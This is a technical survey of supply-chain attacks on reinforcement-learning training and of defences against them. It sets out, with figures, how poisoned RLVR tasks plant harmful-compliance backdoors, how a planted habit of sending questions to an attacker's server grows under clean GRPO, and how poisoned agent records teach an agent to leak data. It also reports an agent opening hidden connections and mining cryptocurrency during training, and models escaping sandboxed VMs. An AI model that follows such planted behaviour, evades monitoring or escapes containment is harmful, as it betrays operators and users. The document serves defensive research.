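Hashes, signatures and build records cannot protect an operator from a supplier who poisoned the material before signing it. An operator who trains a language model with verifiable rewards has to trust at least whoever wrote the tasks and whoever provided the starting model. Automatic grading removes the raters and voters whom an attacker might exploit, but two research groups showed in 2026 that a grader that works perfectly can still reinforce the behaviour an attacker wants.

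### Tasks that reward unsafe answers

*Backdoors in RLVR* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2026) studies attacks on RL with verifiable rewards (RLVR) by someone who contributes tasks and stored solutions to the training set but cannot change the grader or the training program. The attacker wants the trained model to comply with harmful requests when a trigger is present and to refuse them otherwise.

Each poisoned task joins an ordinary problem, such as a mathematics question, to a harmful request. The attacker words the task so that a model that refuses the request also stops before solving the problem. The grader checks only the solution, so it gives 0 to a refusal and 1 to an answer that complies and solves the problem correctly. The stored solution is right and the grader applies it properly, so an operator who checked both would find nothing wrong.

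GRPO turns this difference in scores into a change in behaviour. Guo and colleagues had the model write eight answers to each task. Suppose two answers comply and solve the problem, scoring 1, while six refuse and score 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Their version of GRPO subtracts the average from each score and divides by the standard deviation, which gives +1.7 for each unsafe answer and −0.6 for each refusal, so training favours the unsafe answers. If only one answer had complied, it would have received +2.6, so training reinforces each unsafe answer more strongly when such answers are rare.

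The attack only works if the model already gives some unsafe answers. Safety training makes these rare but doesn't eliminate them, and Guo and colleagues found more as they sampled more answers from a model. If all eight answers are refusals, every score is 0 and the model learns nothing from the task. Similarly, an attacker who poisons votes can't reinforce answers that the model never gives.

The attacker therefore tests candidate tasks on other models first. Guo and colleagues tested them on Llama 3 models, kept the tasks that produced answers both harmful and correct, and then chose those whose results varied most between attempts. On one standard set of harmful requests, the attack success rate was 59.0% with the full procedure, 42.6% without the preference for variable results, and 9.3% without the check that answers were harmful and correct.

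### Two hundred poisoned tasks

The researchers added 200 poisoned tasks to training sets of about 8,000 mathematics, 13,000 science or 10,000 programming problems, so 1.5% to 2.4% of the tasks were poisoned. They trained five open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. The table shows the results for mathematics. The safety score measures how safely the model behaves without the trigger, and higher is better.

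| Model | Harmful answers with the trigger, clean training | Harmful answers with the trigger, poisoned training | Safety score without the trigger, clean training | Safety score without the trigger, poisoned training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 13.5% | 74.4% | 32.5 | 32.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.6% | 67.1% | 33.5 | 33.2 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 11.2% | 64.3% | 37.1 | 36.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 25.7% | 73.2% | 28.2 | 27.6 |
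| Llama3-8B | 10.7% | 75.7% | 22.6 | 22.1 |

The trigger was also tested on clean models, a control that some robot studies lacked. Clean models gave some harmful answers when the trigger was present, but far fewer than poisoned models did. Across all three subjects, the poisoned models gave harmful answers to an average of 69% of triggered requests, compared with 14% for the same models before any training. This rise of 55 percentage points in the detailed results is hard to reconcile with the abstract's figure of 73% for the average loss of safety.

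Without the trigger, an operator would notice very little. Poisoning lowered the safety score by at most 0.6 points, and scores on mathematics problems were about the same as after clean training. Clean training alone lowered Llama3-8B's safety score by 5 points, from 27.6 to 22.6, so an operator who saw a drop could attribute it to normal training.

Adding clean tasks did not weaken the attack, whose success depended on the number of poisoned tasks and hardly at all on their share of the training set. This is probably partly because GRPO compares each answer to a poisoned task only with other answers to the same task. The model also trains on each task five times, regardless of how many other tasks there are.

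Guo and colleagues compared this backdoor with one planted by supervised fine-tuning on the attacker's harmful answers. Fine-tuning needed about 50 examples to match it on familiar kinds of request. But with 200 examples each, the RL backdoor worked on 81.9% of requests from two quite different tests, involving software tools and malicious code, while the fine-tuned one worked on 38.9%. The RL backdoor was also harder to remove. Two backdoor defences cut the fine-tuned version's success rate from 78.8% to 28.5% and 23.5%, but the RL version's only from 68.9% to 57.0% and 61.0%.

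After poisoned mathematics training, a small model that writes out its reasoning before answering gave harmful answers to 84.2% of triggered requests. Longer reasoning did not protect the model, since the rate was 87.0% when the reasoning was long and 83.0% when it was short.

### Reading the tasks before training on them

The attack's main weakness is that the poisoned tasks look odd. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that their trigger is a long set of instructions, which makes it easier to detect than a short phrase. The tasks also contain harmful requests, which are out of place among mathematics problems. A person who read one would probably notice something wrong, and a program that screens for harmful requests could search the whole set. Checking a random sample also works quite well, since with 200 poisoned tasks among 8,200, a sample of 100 would include at least one poisoned task about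 92% of the time.

The researchers tested their defences on finished models, not on the task set, so they did not measure how well such screening works. An attacker could respond by making the requests look more innocent, but this would probably make the backdoor less useful.

An operator can also score the safety of every answer, including answers to mathematics problems. The penalty for an unsafe answer has to be larger than the reward for a correct one. If a correct solution earns 1 point and an unsafe answer loses 1, an answer that is both correct and unsafe scores 0, the same as a refusal, so GRPO reinforces neither over the other. With a penalty of 2, the unsafe answer scores −1 and training favours the refusal. Scoring safety requires a reliable judge, which brings back some of the uncertainty that verifiable rewards were meant to remove.

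### A dormant habit that clean RL strengthens

An attacker can also poison the starting model. Researchers had mostly asked whether a backdoor survives later training. Microsoft's *detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) cites Anthropic's finding that several kinds of safety training failed to remove one. Lai and colleagues asked whether ordinary RL, with clean tasks and an uncompromised grader, could strengthen a weak backdoor.

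The planted habit is to run a command that forwards the model's question to the attacker's server, then use the reply in the answer. The researchers added examples of this to the supervised fine-tuning data for Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, and Claude Haiku 4.5, a small commercial model from Anthropic. Before RL, the models consulted the server on 0% to 0.2% of questions, so an ordinary test would almost certainly have missed the habit.

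The researchers then trained both models with GRPO on public sets of questions in mathematics, science, medicine and database programming. The server looked up each question in the published datasets and returned the stored solution. If it found no match, it sent the question to Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger model than either victim.

Consulting the server therefore earned more reward than working alone. In one run, Qwen3-8B's average accuracy started at 44%. Suppose it writes four answers to a question of that difficulty, consulting the server for one and working out the other three alone. The consulted answer scores 1 and the others score 0.44 on average, so the group's average is about 0.58. The consulted answer is 0.42 above that average, and the others are on average 0.14 below it. GRPO therefore makes consulting more likely, which puts more consulted answers in later groups, so consulting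 quickly becomes more frequent.

The push disappears when all four answers are correct. This happens on easy questions, and also once the model consults the server every time, which is too late to prevent the habit from forming.

In the run that began at 44% accuracy, the share of questions sent to the server rose from 2% to 97%, and accuracy rose with it to 97%. An operator watching only accuracy would have thought training was going extremely well.

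### How far the habit spread

In the main experiment, Qwen3-8B did not consult the server for the first 144 training steps, but by step 300 it did so for nearly every training question. Claude Haiku 4.5 started at about step 40 and reached about 98%. It also consulted the server in three repeat runs with different random seeds, but the rate reached only 40% to 65%.

Both models consulted the server less often on questions from datasets kept out of training than on training questions, at a rate of about 20% for Qwen3-8B and 13% for Claude Haiku 4.5. Adding two more datasets to the RL stage, which would normally be good practice, raised this rate closer to the rate on training questions and so spread the behavior the attacker wanted.

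The timing of the growth is not entirely clear. Lai and colleagues support their explanation with the scores in each group, reporting that answers that involved consultation began to outscore the others at about step 80. But if the model made no calls before step 144, there were no such answers to score at step 80. Accuracy and consultation rose together, which is better evidence that reward drove the change.

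A second version of the attack confined the habit to questions that contained a trigger, a common instruction in multiple-choice tests to give only the letter of the correct answer. After RL, Qwen3-8B consulted the server for about 30% of held-out questions with the trigger and none without it. Claude Haiku 4.5 reached about 73% with the trigger and 7% without it.

The attacker has to choose a phrase that the operator's RL tasks already contain, because RL cannot strengthen a habit that never appears in training. Lai and colleagues found candidates by comparing public training datasets with ordinary web text, so the attacker did not need to see the operator's data. Long formatting instructions worked well as triggers, but short medical phrases did not. Models poisoned with the medical phrases also consulted the server for 28% to 29% of questions without the phrase.

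### What the server can teach the model

Besides seeing the operator's tasks during training, the attacker can go on to read customers' questions after deployment.

The server can also change what the model writes when the model does not consult it. To test this, the researchers had the server add a recommendation for Bambu Lab, a maker of 3D printers, to its replies, with an instruction to copy it. GRPO trains the model directly only on text the model writes, not on text a tool returns. But when Qwen3-8B copied the recommendation into its answer, the recommendation became part of the text it was trained on. The grader gave the answer a score of 1 because the solution was correct, and training reinforced the whole answer, including the recommendation.

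Lai and colleagues then asked the model 103 questions about which 3D printer to buy that had not appeared in training. Mentions of Bambu Lab rose from 7% to 68% during RL, while mentions of Creality, the brand the model had originally preferred, fell from 64% to 21%. An attacker could cause this shift without writing any of the RL tasks or changing any reward.

Insecure code spread in the same way. The server added programming examples that would let an outsider slip commands into a program. After RL, Qwen3-8B wrote this kind of code in 72% of its answers to new programming requests, up from 6%, even though the researchers counted only answers written without consulting the server. The result depended on how many examples they had planted before RL:

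| Model | Poisoned examples before RL | Insecure code at the start of RL | Insecure code at the end of RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0 | 2% | 2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 80 | 4% | 26% |
| Qwen3-8B | 100 | 6% | 52% |
| Qwen3-8B | 300 | 6% | 72% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano-30B | 50 | 12% | 22% |

The first row is a control, in which the same RL training without the planted habit did not produce insecure code. The last row suggests the effect can be much weaker in another model, although that model also received fewer poisoned examples than Qwen3-8B did in any poisoned run.

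The brand attack failed on Claude Haiku 4.5, which identified the recommendation as advertising and refused to copy it. The model still kept consulting the server, because an ordinary request for an answer contained nothing suspicious. Lai and colleagues do not report an insecure-code test on Claude Haiku 4.5. They warn that safety training may not block a bias subtler than an advertisement.

### The conditions for amplification

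For clean RL to strengthen the habit, several things have to be true at once:

- The starting model has the habit strongly enough for it to appear during RL.
- The training environment lets the model run commands and connect to outside servers.
- The attacker's server stays reachable while RL is running.
- The server's answers earn more than the model's own, which is easiest when the operator uses public tasks with published solutions.
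- The RL tasks resemble the examples that planted the habit.

The experiments favoured the attacker on most of these points. The server's lookup table covered every question in training and evaluation, which a real attacker could not count on. Private tasks would make the server less useful, and a leading model might get little help from a weaker one. But the server doesn't have to be better than the model at everything, because the model can use the helpful parts of a reply and ignore the rest.

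RL did not amplify the backdoor when Lai and colleagues repeated the 600-step run with a second starting model, which they had fine-tuned on data with a 2% poisoning rate. They describe 2% as lower than the rate in the successful run, but an appendix puts the poisoned share in their experiments below 1%, so the poisoning rate needed for amplification is uncertain. On Qwen3-8B, the version with a trigger began to work at 40 to 45 examples, while the version without one needed about 3,000 for a similar result.

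The researchers consider the attack hard to carry out, because the attacker has to poison an earlier stage of training and also keep a server reachable throughout RL. Blocking either one stops the attack. Many other backdoors need only the earlier poisoning, but RL will strengthen them only if the answers they produce earn more reward than the model's other answers, and should weaken them if those answers earn less.

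### How a starting model acquires such a habit

Someone other than the company that supplies the model can also carry out an attack. Developers often train AI agents on records of another agent at work, which show each web page or tool result and the action that followed. *Malice in Agentland* tested attacks through these records, the starting model, and the websites and tools that the recorded agent uses.

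Tampering with websites requires the least access. Suppose a developer sends a capable "teacher" agent to browse the web and keeps the records to train a cheaper model. An attacker who controls one of the websites hides a trigger in a page, along with an instruction to send private information to an outside address. If the teacher obeys, the developer records the mistake as an example to imitate. The cheaper model then learns to send private information whenever it encounters the trigger, even without the instruction.

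*Malice in Agentland* reports results for this test on two sets of tasks, one in which an agent handles customer service for a shop and one in which it uses websites. The training data contained 200 poisoned records among about 4,000 (5%) for the first set and 1,242 among about 54,000 (2.3%) for the second. The paper reports that a small number of poisoned records was enough to make an agent leak confidential information more than 80% of the time. Four models designed to flag unsafe behaviour and one method that inspects a model's weights failed to detect or prevent the leaks.

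These agents learned by imitation, not from rewards, so the results do not show what RL would do to the planted behaviour. Still, the method could supply the poisoned examples that the attack by Lai and colleagues needs. Neither the developer who collected the records nor the operator who ran the RL would then have deliberately done anything wrong. Nobody has tested the two attacks together.

Security companies are also treating the later stages of training as a supply-chain problem. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026), a November report from Microsoft's security researchers, discusses how poisoned datasets and poisoned model checkpoints can cause coding agents to run an attacker's code. Two days earlier, Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) described backdooring a capable agent model by editing fewer than ten neurons. This resembles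 InfrectroRL's attack on game-playing policies, although in Microsoft's work advanced AI agents identified the abnormal edits.

AISLE's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel* demonstrates models that fix security flaws correctly in ordinary projects but insert an extra line when the code belongs to the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. The line only logs a message, but it could have been harmful. The models recognise the kernel from its file names and coding style, so, as with the angry-tone trigger, defenders have no fixed phrase to search for.

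### Why the detectors missed the calls

Lai and colleagues tried two automatic detectors on a 1% sample of the answers that Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote during RL. The first, Llama Guard 3, flags toxic or dangerous text. It flagged 13 of 409 answers, and none of the 13 involved the attacker's server. This is unsurprising because a request for the answer to a mathematics problem contains nothing toxic.

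The second was an auditor, another copy of Claude Haiku instructed to look for suspicious behaviour. Even after the researchers revised its instructions several times, only one of the 22 answers it flagged contained a real call, a precision of 4.5%.

The researchers suggest that a reviewer looking specifically for unusual tool use would probably do better. That may be true of a person, but their final instructions already told the auditor to flag requests to outside servers, so the poor result counts against this auditor more than the suggestion implies. They also do not report how many calls the sample contained, so the precision does not show how many the auditor missed.

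A language model may be the wrong tool for this job. The model being trained has to issue a command to consult the server, and the training environment has to carry it out, so an ordinary program can record every command and the address it contacts. If a run that is supposed to involve arithmetic contacts the same unfamiliar address thousands of times, nobody needs to judge whether any single answer looks suspicious.

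### Cutting off and watching the network

Alibaba's experience with its ROME agent supports this kind of monitoring. Lai and colleagues report that during RL, the agent opened a hidden connection from Alibaba's systems to an outside machine and diverted processors to mining cryptocurrency. Monitoring of the training run missed this, and the company learned of it only from firewall alerts at its cloud service. Lai and colleagues describe the behaviour as spontaneous, so this was not a poisoning attack. But a firewall can catch a planted habit in the same way, because its alerts don't depend on why a model makes a connection.

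A stronger measure is to train without a live internet connection. *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* (Campbell, 2026) reported that OpenAI adopted this measure for its most advanced models in October 2026, after a series of incidents. The models use a stored copy of the web instead, according to *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models* (Kitson, 2026). In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described containment during research as the first of several layers of protection, followed by monitoring when staff begin to use a model and further safeguards on release.

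Complete isolation is difficult. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes how the company used its strongest models to attack its own containment. The models found new routes to the internet and ways to escape from hardened virtual machines, which are simulated computers meant to confine the programs they run. SecurityWeek reports that OpenAI also rearranged its network so that breaking into a single job would not be enough to reach the internet.

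If isolation fails, the operator needs to stop the run quickly. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks training and evaluation jobs and halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. This would limit how many questions reach an attacker's server after someone notices the problem, but by then a model like the ones in the experiment could already have sent out much of the training set.

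OpenAI introduced its measures in response to its own models' behaviour, but they should also defeat the attack by Lai and colleagues during RL. If the server is unreachable, trying to consult it does not improve the model's score, so GRPO should not reinforce the habit. Isolation may not remove the habit, though, because a model that tries to consult the server once in a thousand answers gives training very few chances to discourage it. The weak tendency could remain when the operator later gives the finished model internet access.

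Isolation also doesn't stop poisoned tasks like those Guo and colleagues used, since they never require a connection. A stored copy of the web can still contain pages with hidden instructions, but the operator can inspect those pages once and be sure that nobody changes them afterwards. Some planted behaviour can also do damage inside a closed network. *Malice in Agentland* lists deleting data and changing permissions as alternatives for an attacker whose agent cannot contact the outside world.

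Some operators cannot isolate training completely because their agents have to practise with live services. They can instead allow connections only to approved addresses and record every connection. They need to choose the addresses carefully, because an approved website that lets anyone post or upload material could still carry messages to an attacker.

### Testing the model after RL

An operator who tests only the starting model is testing too early. Before RL, the models in the experiment consulted the server for at most 0.2% of questions. At 0.2%, a 500-question test would produce one call on average and have about a 37% chance of producing none. After RL, the rate was 13%, and the same test would produce about 65 calls.

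The version with a trigger is harder to find, but a tester can look for it by running the finished model on a sample of the operator's RL tasks. The trigger must occur often in those tasks, or RL could not have strengthened the habit, so the sample should contain it many times even if the tester doesn't know what it is. This test would not work for a backdoor that was already strong before RL, because its trigger need not appear in the RL tasks.

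The test environment should give the model tools for attempting outside connections, because without them a habit of making such attempts would go undetected. It should block each attempt and record the intended destination. A decoy server that returns plausible answers would show what the model does with those answers, including whether it copies an advertisement.

Recording connections will not reveal a bias that the model has already learned, since Qwen3-8B recommended Bambu Lab without contacting the server. To find such a bias, an operator can give the model the same questions before and after RL and look for changes that the training tasks do not explain. For example, training on mathematics and science questions should not change which printer a model recommends. Choosing the questions is difficult, because an operator has no reason to ask about printers. Records of unexplained connections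 during training would be a reason to test more widely, and the text returned by the server, if the operator had saved it, would show exactly what to test for.

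## Checking a trained policy for hidden triggers before deployment

Comparing a model before and after training works only for someone who has the earlier version. An operator who buys a finished policy usually just measures its return, which seldom exposes a backdoor. Suppose the trigger appears by chance in one state in a million. The probability that 100,000 test steps never include it is (1 − 0.000001)^100,000, or about 90%. The operator would need about three million steps for a 95% chance of meeting the trigger at least once, and might still not notice it. If a clean robot crashes once in 50,000 steps, a three-million-step test contains about 60 ordinary crashes, with nothing to distinguish them from the one the trigger caused.

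Researchers have therefore tried to strip triggers out of the policy's input, to reconstruct them, or to spot the policy's reaction to them.

### Filtering the policy's input

*Provable Defense against Backdoor Policies in Reinforcement Learning* (Bharti, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) proposes a filter that sits between the sensors and the policy. The defender first runs the policy in a clean environment, records its observations and calculates the directions in which they vary most, which together form the "safe subspace". During deployment, the filter projects each observation onto this subspace, discarding everything outside it, and passes the result to the unchanged policy.

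Suppose a robot's observation consists of its left and right wheel speeds, and the two are always equal in clean data. The safe subspace is then the line where left equals right. If a trigger changes (3, 3) to (4, 2), the nearest point on the line is (3, 3), so the filter removes the trigger completely. But a trigger that changes (3, 3) to (4, 4) stays on the line, so the filter leaves it unchanged.

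The guarantee covers only triggers outside the safe subspace. For those, the filtered policy's return is within ε of the best possible, given on the order of D/((1 − γ)⁴ε²) clean interactions, where D is the number of values in an observation. Halving ε requires four times as much data, and raising the discount factor γ from 0.9 to 0.99 requires 10,000 times as much. In practice, less data than the formula gives can be enough. In Vyas's tests on the Atari game Breakout, about 21,000 clean observations were enough to neutralise a simple trigger. The calculation ran for several days, longer than it took to train the agent.

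In *ORAN-DEFEND*, Uddin, Lotfi and colleagues (2026) measured what happens when a trigger lies partly inside the safe subspace. Their policies control mobile phone networks and read the 20 latest values of eight measurements, such as signal strength and error rate. In this test, the trigger imitated a real drop in network quality. The researchers also tried an autoencoder, a neural network trained to reproduce normal observations, which tends to turn abnormal observations into normal-looking ones. BadRL, in the first row, is an attack that poisons only the steps where the agent's choice matters most.

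| Attack | Share of the trigger's size outside the safe subspace | Lost return recovered by projection | Lost return recovered by the autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadRL | 98.5% | 100% | 100% |
| SleeperNets | 67.4% | 22.1% | 94.7% |
| Q-Incept | 45.2% | 0.1% | 96.0% |
| TrojDRL | 36.0% | 0.0% | 100% |

In a separate test with triggers wholly outside the subspace, projection recovered 100% of the lost return for all four attacks. This result was nearly guaranteed, because the researchers had built those triggers by removing the part that projection would let through.

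The autoencoder's results should also be interpreted cautiously, because the policy had only two actions and one of them was always the harmful one. A filter that replaced every observation with a typical one would score well in this test, even if it destroyed information that a real controller needs.

### Triggers that look normal

An attacker who knows about the filter can design a trigger to get past it. Vyas, Hicks and Mavroudis (2024), in *Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors in the Neural Activation Space*, focused on the filter because it did not depend on the environment, the network's design or the attacker. In Breakout, the filter removed a white square in the corner of the screen. But when the researchers used a missing tile in the game's wall of bricks as the trigger, the filter left it in place. The gap looks like part of the game, although the rules never produce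 it in that position. Using more clean data or changing the number of dimensions didn't help much.

Vyas's thesis traces this failure to the assumptions behind the guarantee:

- Clean observations stay close to the safe subspace.
- The policy's output changes only gradually as its input changes.
- The trigger lies entirely outside the safe subspace.

The missing tile breaks the third assumption. InfrectroRL, the attack that edits a finished policy's weights, makes the second hard to satisfy with a useful limit. Uddin and colleagues' bound is proportional to L, a limit on how fast the policy's output can change with its input. In the earlier example of InfrectroRL, the edited network multiplied a small signal by 10,000. With an L that large, the bound guarantees nothing, though the filter may still work.

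Vyas finds similar weaknesses in other defences. One detector learns from a collection of clean and backdoored agents, but a defender seldom has examples of the backdoor to train on. Most of the methods need a lot of computing power. When the thesis was written, most had been tried mainly on Atari games, and few had been tested by anyone except their inventors.

### Reconstructing the trigger and retraining

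Three defences from 2023 and 2024 try to work out what the trigger is and then train the policy to ignore it.

PolicyCleanse deals with triggers that consist of an opponent's moves. It trains a second agent, rewarded for the victim's losses, to find moves that make the victim fail. The defender then retrains the victim on a mix of ordinary games and games containing those moves.

BIRD looks for triggers in the observation. Many attacks give the policy false rewards for behaving as the attacker wants when the trigger appears, which raises the policy's estimate of a triggered state's value. So BIRD searches for a small, compact change to the observation that produces such a rise, then applies the change in a clean environment. If the real return drops sharply, BIRD treats the policy as backdoored, resets the neurons that respond most strongly to the reconstructed trigger, and retrains the policy.

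SHINE records the policy in an environment where the trigger may be present, finds the steps that led to bad results, and identifies the parts of the observation that mattered most at those steps. It then retrains the policy to do well despite them. SHINE cannot find a trigger that never appears in the recordings.

BIRD and SHINE both failed against InfrectroRL, and not only in Pong. Vyas and colleagues also compared agents attacked with TrojDRL and agents edited with InfrectroRL in two other games:

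| Game | Defence | Score after defence, TrojDRL | Score after defence, InfrectroRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | SHINE | 330 | 5 |
| Breakout | BIRD | 275 | 17 |
| Space Invaders | SHINE | 545 | 190 |
| Space Invaders | BIRD | 548 | 264 |

BIRD has difficulty with InfrectroRL, probably in part because the attack uses no false rewards, so nothing has raised the value estimates that BIRD searches. Daze, the malicious-simulator attack, should cause the same difficulty, because in its worked example a triggered state was worth at most 10, the same as the ordinary state.

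Independent tests have been less favourable than the original papers. Chen and colleagues ran SHINE's official code and exchanged emails with its first author, but could not reproduce the published results. When they gave PolicyCleanse 1,000 practice episodes in a contest between simulated humanoids, it found a trigger in 60.9% of trials, compared with 80% in the original paper, which used 3,000 episodes.

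A trigger that requires an exact match is harder still to reconstruct. In *PolicyGuard*, Guo and Huang (2026) hid the malicious behaviour in an if-statement that switches to a second policy when the trigger appears. They scored each detector by how often it ranked a triggered step above a normal one. Guessing would score 0.5, and PolicyCleanse scored 0.503. A learned backdoor probably responds a little to inputs close to the trigger, which can guide a search, whereas an if-statement responds only to the exact trigger. A user can block this version of the attack, like the malicious practice opponent, by refusing to run the supplier's code.

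### Watching the policy's reactions

The missing tile led Vyas, Hicks and Mavroudis to look inside the network instead of at its input. They tested this in a small grid world where an agent has to reach a goal without stepping into lava. The trigger was a cross-shaped arrangement of ordinary lava squares. They recorded the normal range of activity for each neuron in a set over 10,000 clean episodes. The detector counts the neurons whose activity falls outside their normal range and raises an alarm if there are too many.

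The best version set the normal range between the 2nd and 98th percentiles. It detected 92% of the episodes that contained the trigger and raised a false alarm in 3% of the others. That is a good result for a method that needs so little computation, but triggers are rare. If one episode in 10,000 contains the trigger, the operator gets about 300 false alarms for each real attack.

Vyas and colleagues did not test the detector against an attacker who trains the network to keep its activity within the normal range. InfrectroRL might evade the detector even without such training. About 4% of readings fall outside the range by chance, and InfrectroRL sends its signal through only one neuron in each layer, which might barely change the number of out-of-range readings.

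PolicyGuard works without access to the network. It uses a Gaussian process, a statistical model that attaches an uncertainty to each prediction, which grows as the input moves away from the data used to fit the model. Guo and Huang fitted the model to 20,000 episodes from a clean environment. The model needs complete episodes, so at each new step PolicyGuard joins the episode so far to the endings of many stored episodes. It then averages the middle half of the resulting uncertainties, and a high average suggests that the policy is behaving unusually.

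PolicyGuard scored 0.86 on average against triggers in the image and 0.86 against triggers in an opponent's moves. It scored 0.87 and 0.88 against the if-statement versions, since it examines behaviour regardless of its source. Its error rates are still too high to justify stopping a robot at every alarm. Against Q-Incept in Pong, PolicyGuard caught 75% of triggered steps and wrongly flagged 10% of normal ones, or about 20 false alarms in 200 normal steps.

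Guo and Huang also tested attackers who knew how the detector worked and chose malicious actions close enough to the victim's normal ones that the uncertainty looked ordinary. At the usual poisoning rate of 20%, the victim did not learn the backdoor. Above 40% the backdoor began to work, but the victim played noticeably worse without the trigger, and the uncertainty rose well above normal. These results are encouraging, but they cover only two games and one way of adapting to the detector. In both games the attacker wanted the victim to lose, which takes a series of bad moves, whereas an attack on a robot at a crossing might only need to make it brake slightly late.

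### Searching for the trigger by planning

Plan2Cleanse, which Chen and colleagues published in May 2026, treats the hunt for a trigger as a game in which the tester plays the attacker. It needs a simulator, but no clean data and no access to the policy's weights. The search goes like this:

1. The tester starts the simulator in some state and chooses a move for the opponent.
2. The victim responds. The tester takes the victim's reward and reverses its sign, so a fall counts as a success.
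3. The move becomes a branch in a tree of possible sequences. The search spends more of its effort on the branches that have hurt the victim most.
4. At the end, the tester replays the most damaging sequences to check that they work reliably.

Each branch keeps its best score for the attacker instead of its average, because a trigger that works in one sequence out of hundreds would barely change the average.

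A robot opponent has infinitely many possible motor commands, so the search cannot try them all. Sometimes it picks a command at random. Otherwise it picks one that is closer to the most damaging command so far than to any other it has tried. Suppose commands run from 0 to 1 and the search has tried 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9, of which 0.9 hurt the victim most. Unless the search picks at random, its next command will be between 0.7 and 1. As the search adds commands, this region shrinks.

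The table shows how often each method found a working trigger within 1,000 episodes. The first two rows cover contests between simulated robots. In the other rows, the policy controls a simulated phone network, and the backdoors differ in how reliably they respond to their trigger.

| Task | Random moves | PolicyCleanse | Plan2Cleanse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robots | 58.6% | 59.5% | 94.6% |
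| Humanoid robots | 3.0% | 60.9% | 99.7% |
| Phone network, responds almost always | 1.3% | 94.9% | 93.6% |
| Phone network, responds sometimes | 2.0% | 48.4% | 90.6% |
| Phone network, responds rarely | 1.5% | 12.1% | 73.5% |

The last row matters most for security, because a careful attacker might accept an unreliable trigger in exchange for a better chance of passing the test. In the first row, random moves set off the four-legged robots' backdoors in more than half of the trials, so an operator should try random moves before anything more elaborate.

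Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the search can miss rare triggers, and they did not test it against an attacker who knew the method. Such an attacker could, for example, delay the damage until after the period the search covers, which was only 10 steps in the humanoid and phone-network tasks and 60 in the four-legged one. The attacker could also require an exact sequence of moves, as in the if-statement attack, so that the search would have no near misses to guide it.

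For triggers in an image, Plan2Cleanse uses a different procedure. It divides an Atari screen into 49 squares and covers each in turn. If only one square changes the policy's action when covered, that square gets a vote. For a checkerboard trigger, 60 of 64 votes went to the correct square, but the trigger was already present in 10% of the frames. The procedure can locate a trigger during an attack, but it would not have found the foam shape in the Daze experiments unless the shape was already in view.

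### Correcting the policy while it runs

Once Plan2Cleanse has found a trigger, it can protect the system without retraining. When an opponent's move resembles part of a known trigger, it simulates several alternative actions a few steps ahead and carries out the best one. Otherwise, the policy acts as usual.

In the phone network, this restored data rates to at least 11.5 gigabytes per second, compared with 12.1 for a clean policy. In the humanoid contest, it raised the victim's win rate under attack from 34.7% to 53.3%. The clean agent won only 47.0%, which suggests that planning ahead improves play in general. Chen and colleagues do not report results for a clean agent with the same planner, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from suppressing the backdoor. With the four-legged robots, retraining with PolicyCleanse worked better than planning ahead. The victim won 40.3% of contests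 after retraining, compared with 31.3% with the planner.

Each correction took about 2,000 simulated steps in the robot contests. In the phone network it took only about 50, which ran in 26 milliseconds on a desktop computer. That fits the network's control cycle of 10 milliseconds to one second. The researchers don't report how long a correction took for the robots, which have much less time to respond during a fall.

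### When the clean data may not be clean

An operator who trained in a malicious simulator may lack the clean data that most of these methods need. Uddin and colleagues tested a filter whose supposedly clean data was 10% contaminated. Against the BadRL attack, the return it recovered fell from 99.9% to zero, because the filter had learned to treat the trigger as normal. The contamination made no difference for triggers wholly outside the safe subspace.

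Plan2Cleanse doesn't need clean data, but it still needs a simulator that no one has tampered with. If the operator searched for triggers in the simulator that planted the Daze backdoor, a robot that obeyed the trigger might come to no harm, and the search would find nothing.

Collecting clean data on the real machine instead could take minutes or days, depending on the method. At ten observations a second, the 21,000 that the projection filter needed in Breakout would take 35 minutes. PolicyGuard's 20,000 episodes of up to 200 steps could take more than four and a half days of continuous running. A robot would probably need longer in both cases, because consecutive camera images are nearly identical and the operator needs variety.

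### Which methods can serve as an acceptance test

The table compares what the defender must have. It builds on a comparison by Chen and colleagues.

| Method | Clean data | Access to weights | Test environment | Extra work while the system runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Projection filter | Yes | No | Clean | One projection per step |
| PolicyCleanse | No | Yes | One with an opponent the tester controls | None after retraining |
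| BIRD | Yes | Yes | Clean | None after retraining |
| SHINE | No | Yes | One where the trigger may appear | None after retraining |
| Neuron activity | Yes | Yes | Clean | Counting unusual neurons |
| PolicyGuard | Yes | No | Clean | Scoring every step |
| Plan2Cleanse | No | No | Trusted simulator | None for detection; about 50 to 2,000 simulated steps per correction |

Only Plan2Cleanse is close to usable as an acceptance test today, and only for triggers made of another agent's actions. The operator has good reason to reject a policy if Plan2Cleanse finds a trigger, but learns much less if it finds nothing, because it missed 26.5% of the least responsive backdoors. Repeating the search helps. If misses were independent, three searches would all miss only about 2% of the time, but some policies are harder to search than others, so the real improvement would be smaller.

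The other methods cannot establish that a policy is safe to deploy. PolicyGuard and the neuron detector could flag suspicious moments in a supervised trial for a person to review. The projection filter is a reasonable extra defense against crude triggers. BIRD and SHINE can repair some backdoored policies, but a repaired policy may still contain a backdoor.

An acceptance test can't detect changes made to the policy after the test. Vyas's thesis includes an attack that plants a backdoor in a clean policy by flipping bits in memory while the policy is running. To detect this attack, the operator would have to keep comparing the weights in memory with those of the policy that passed the test.

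### Limiting what the policy can do

A physical system can have a further safeguard that does not depend on finding the trigger. A small program between the policy and the motors checks each command and blocks or weakens dangerous ones, whatever caused them.

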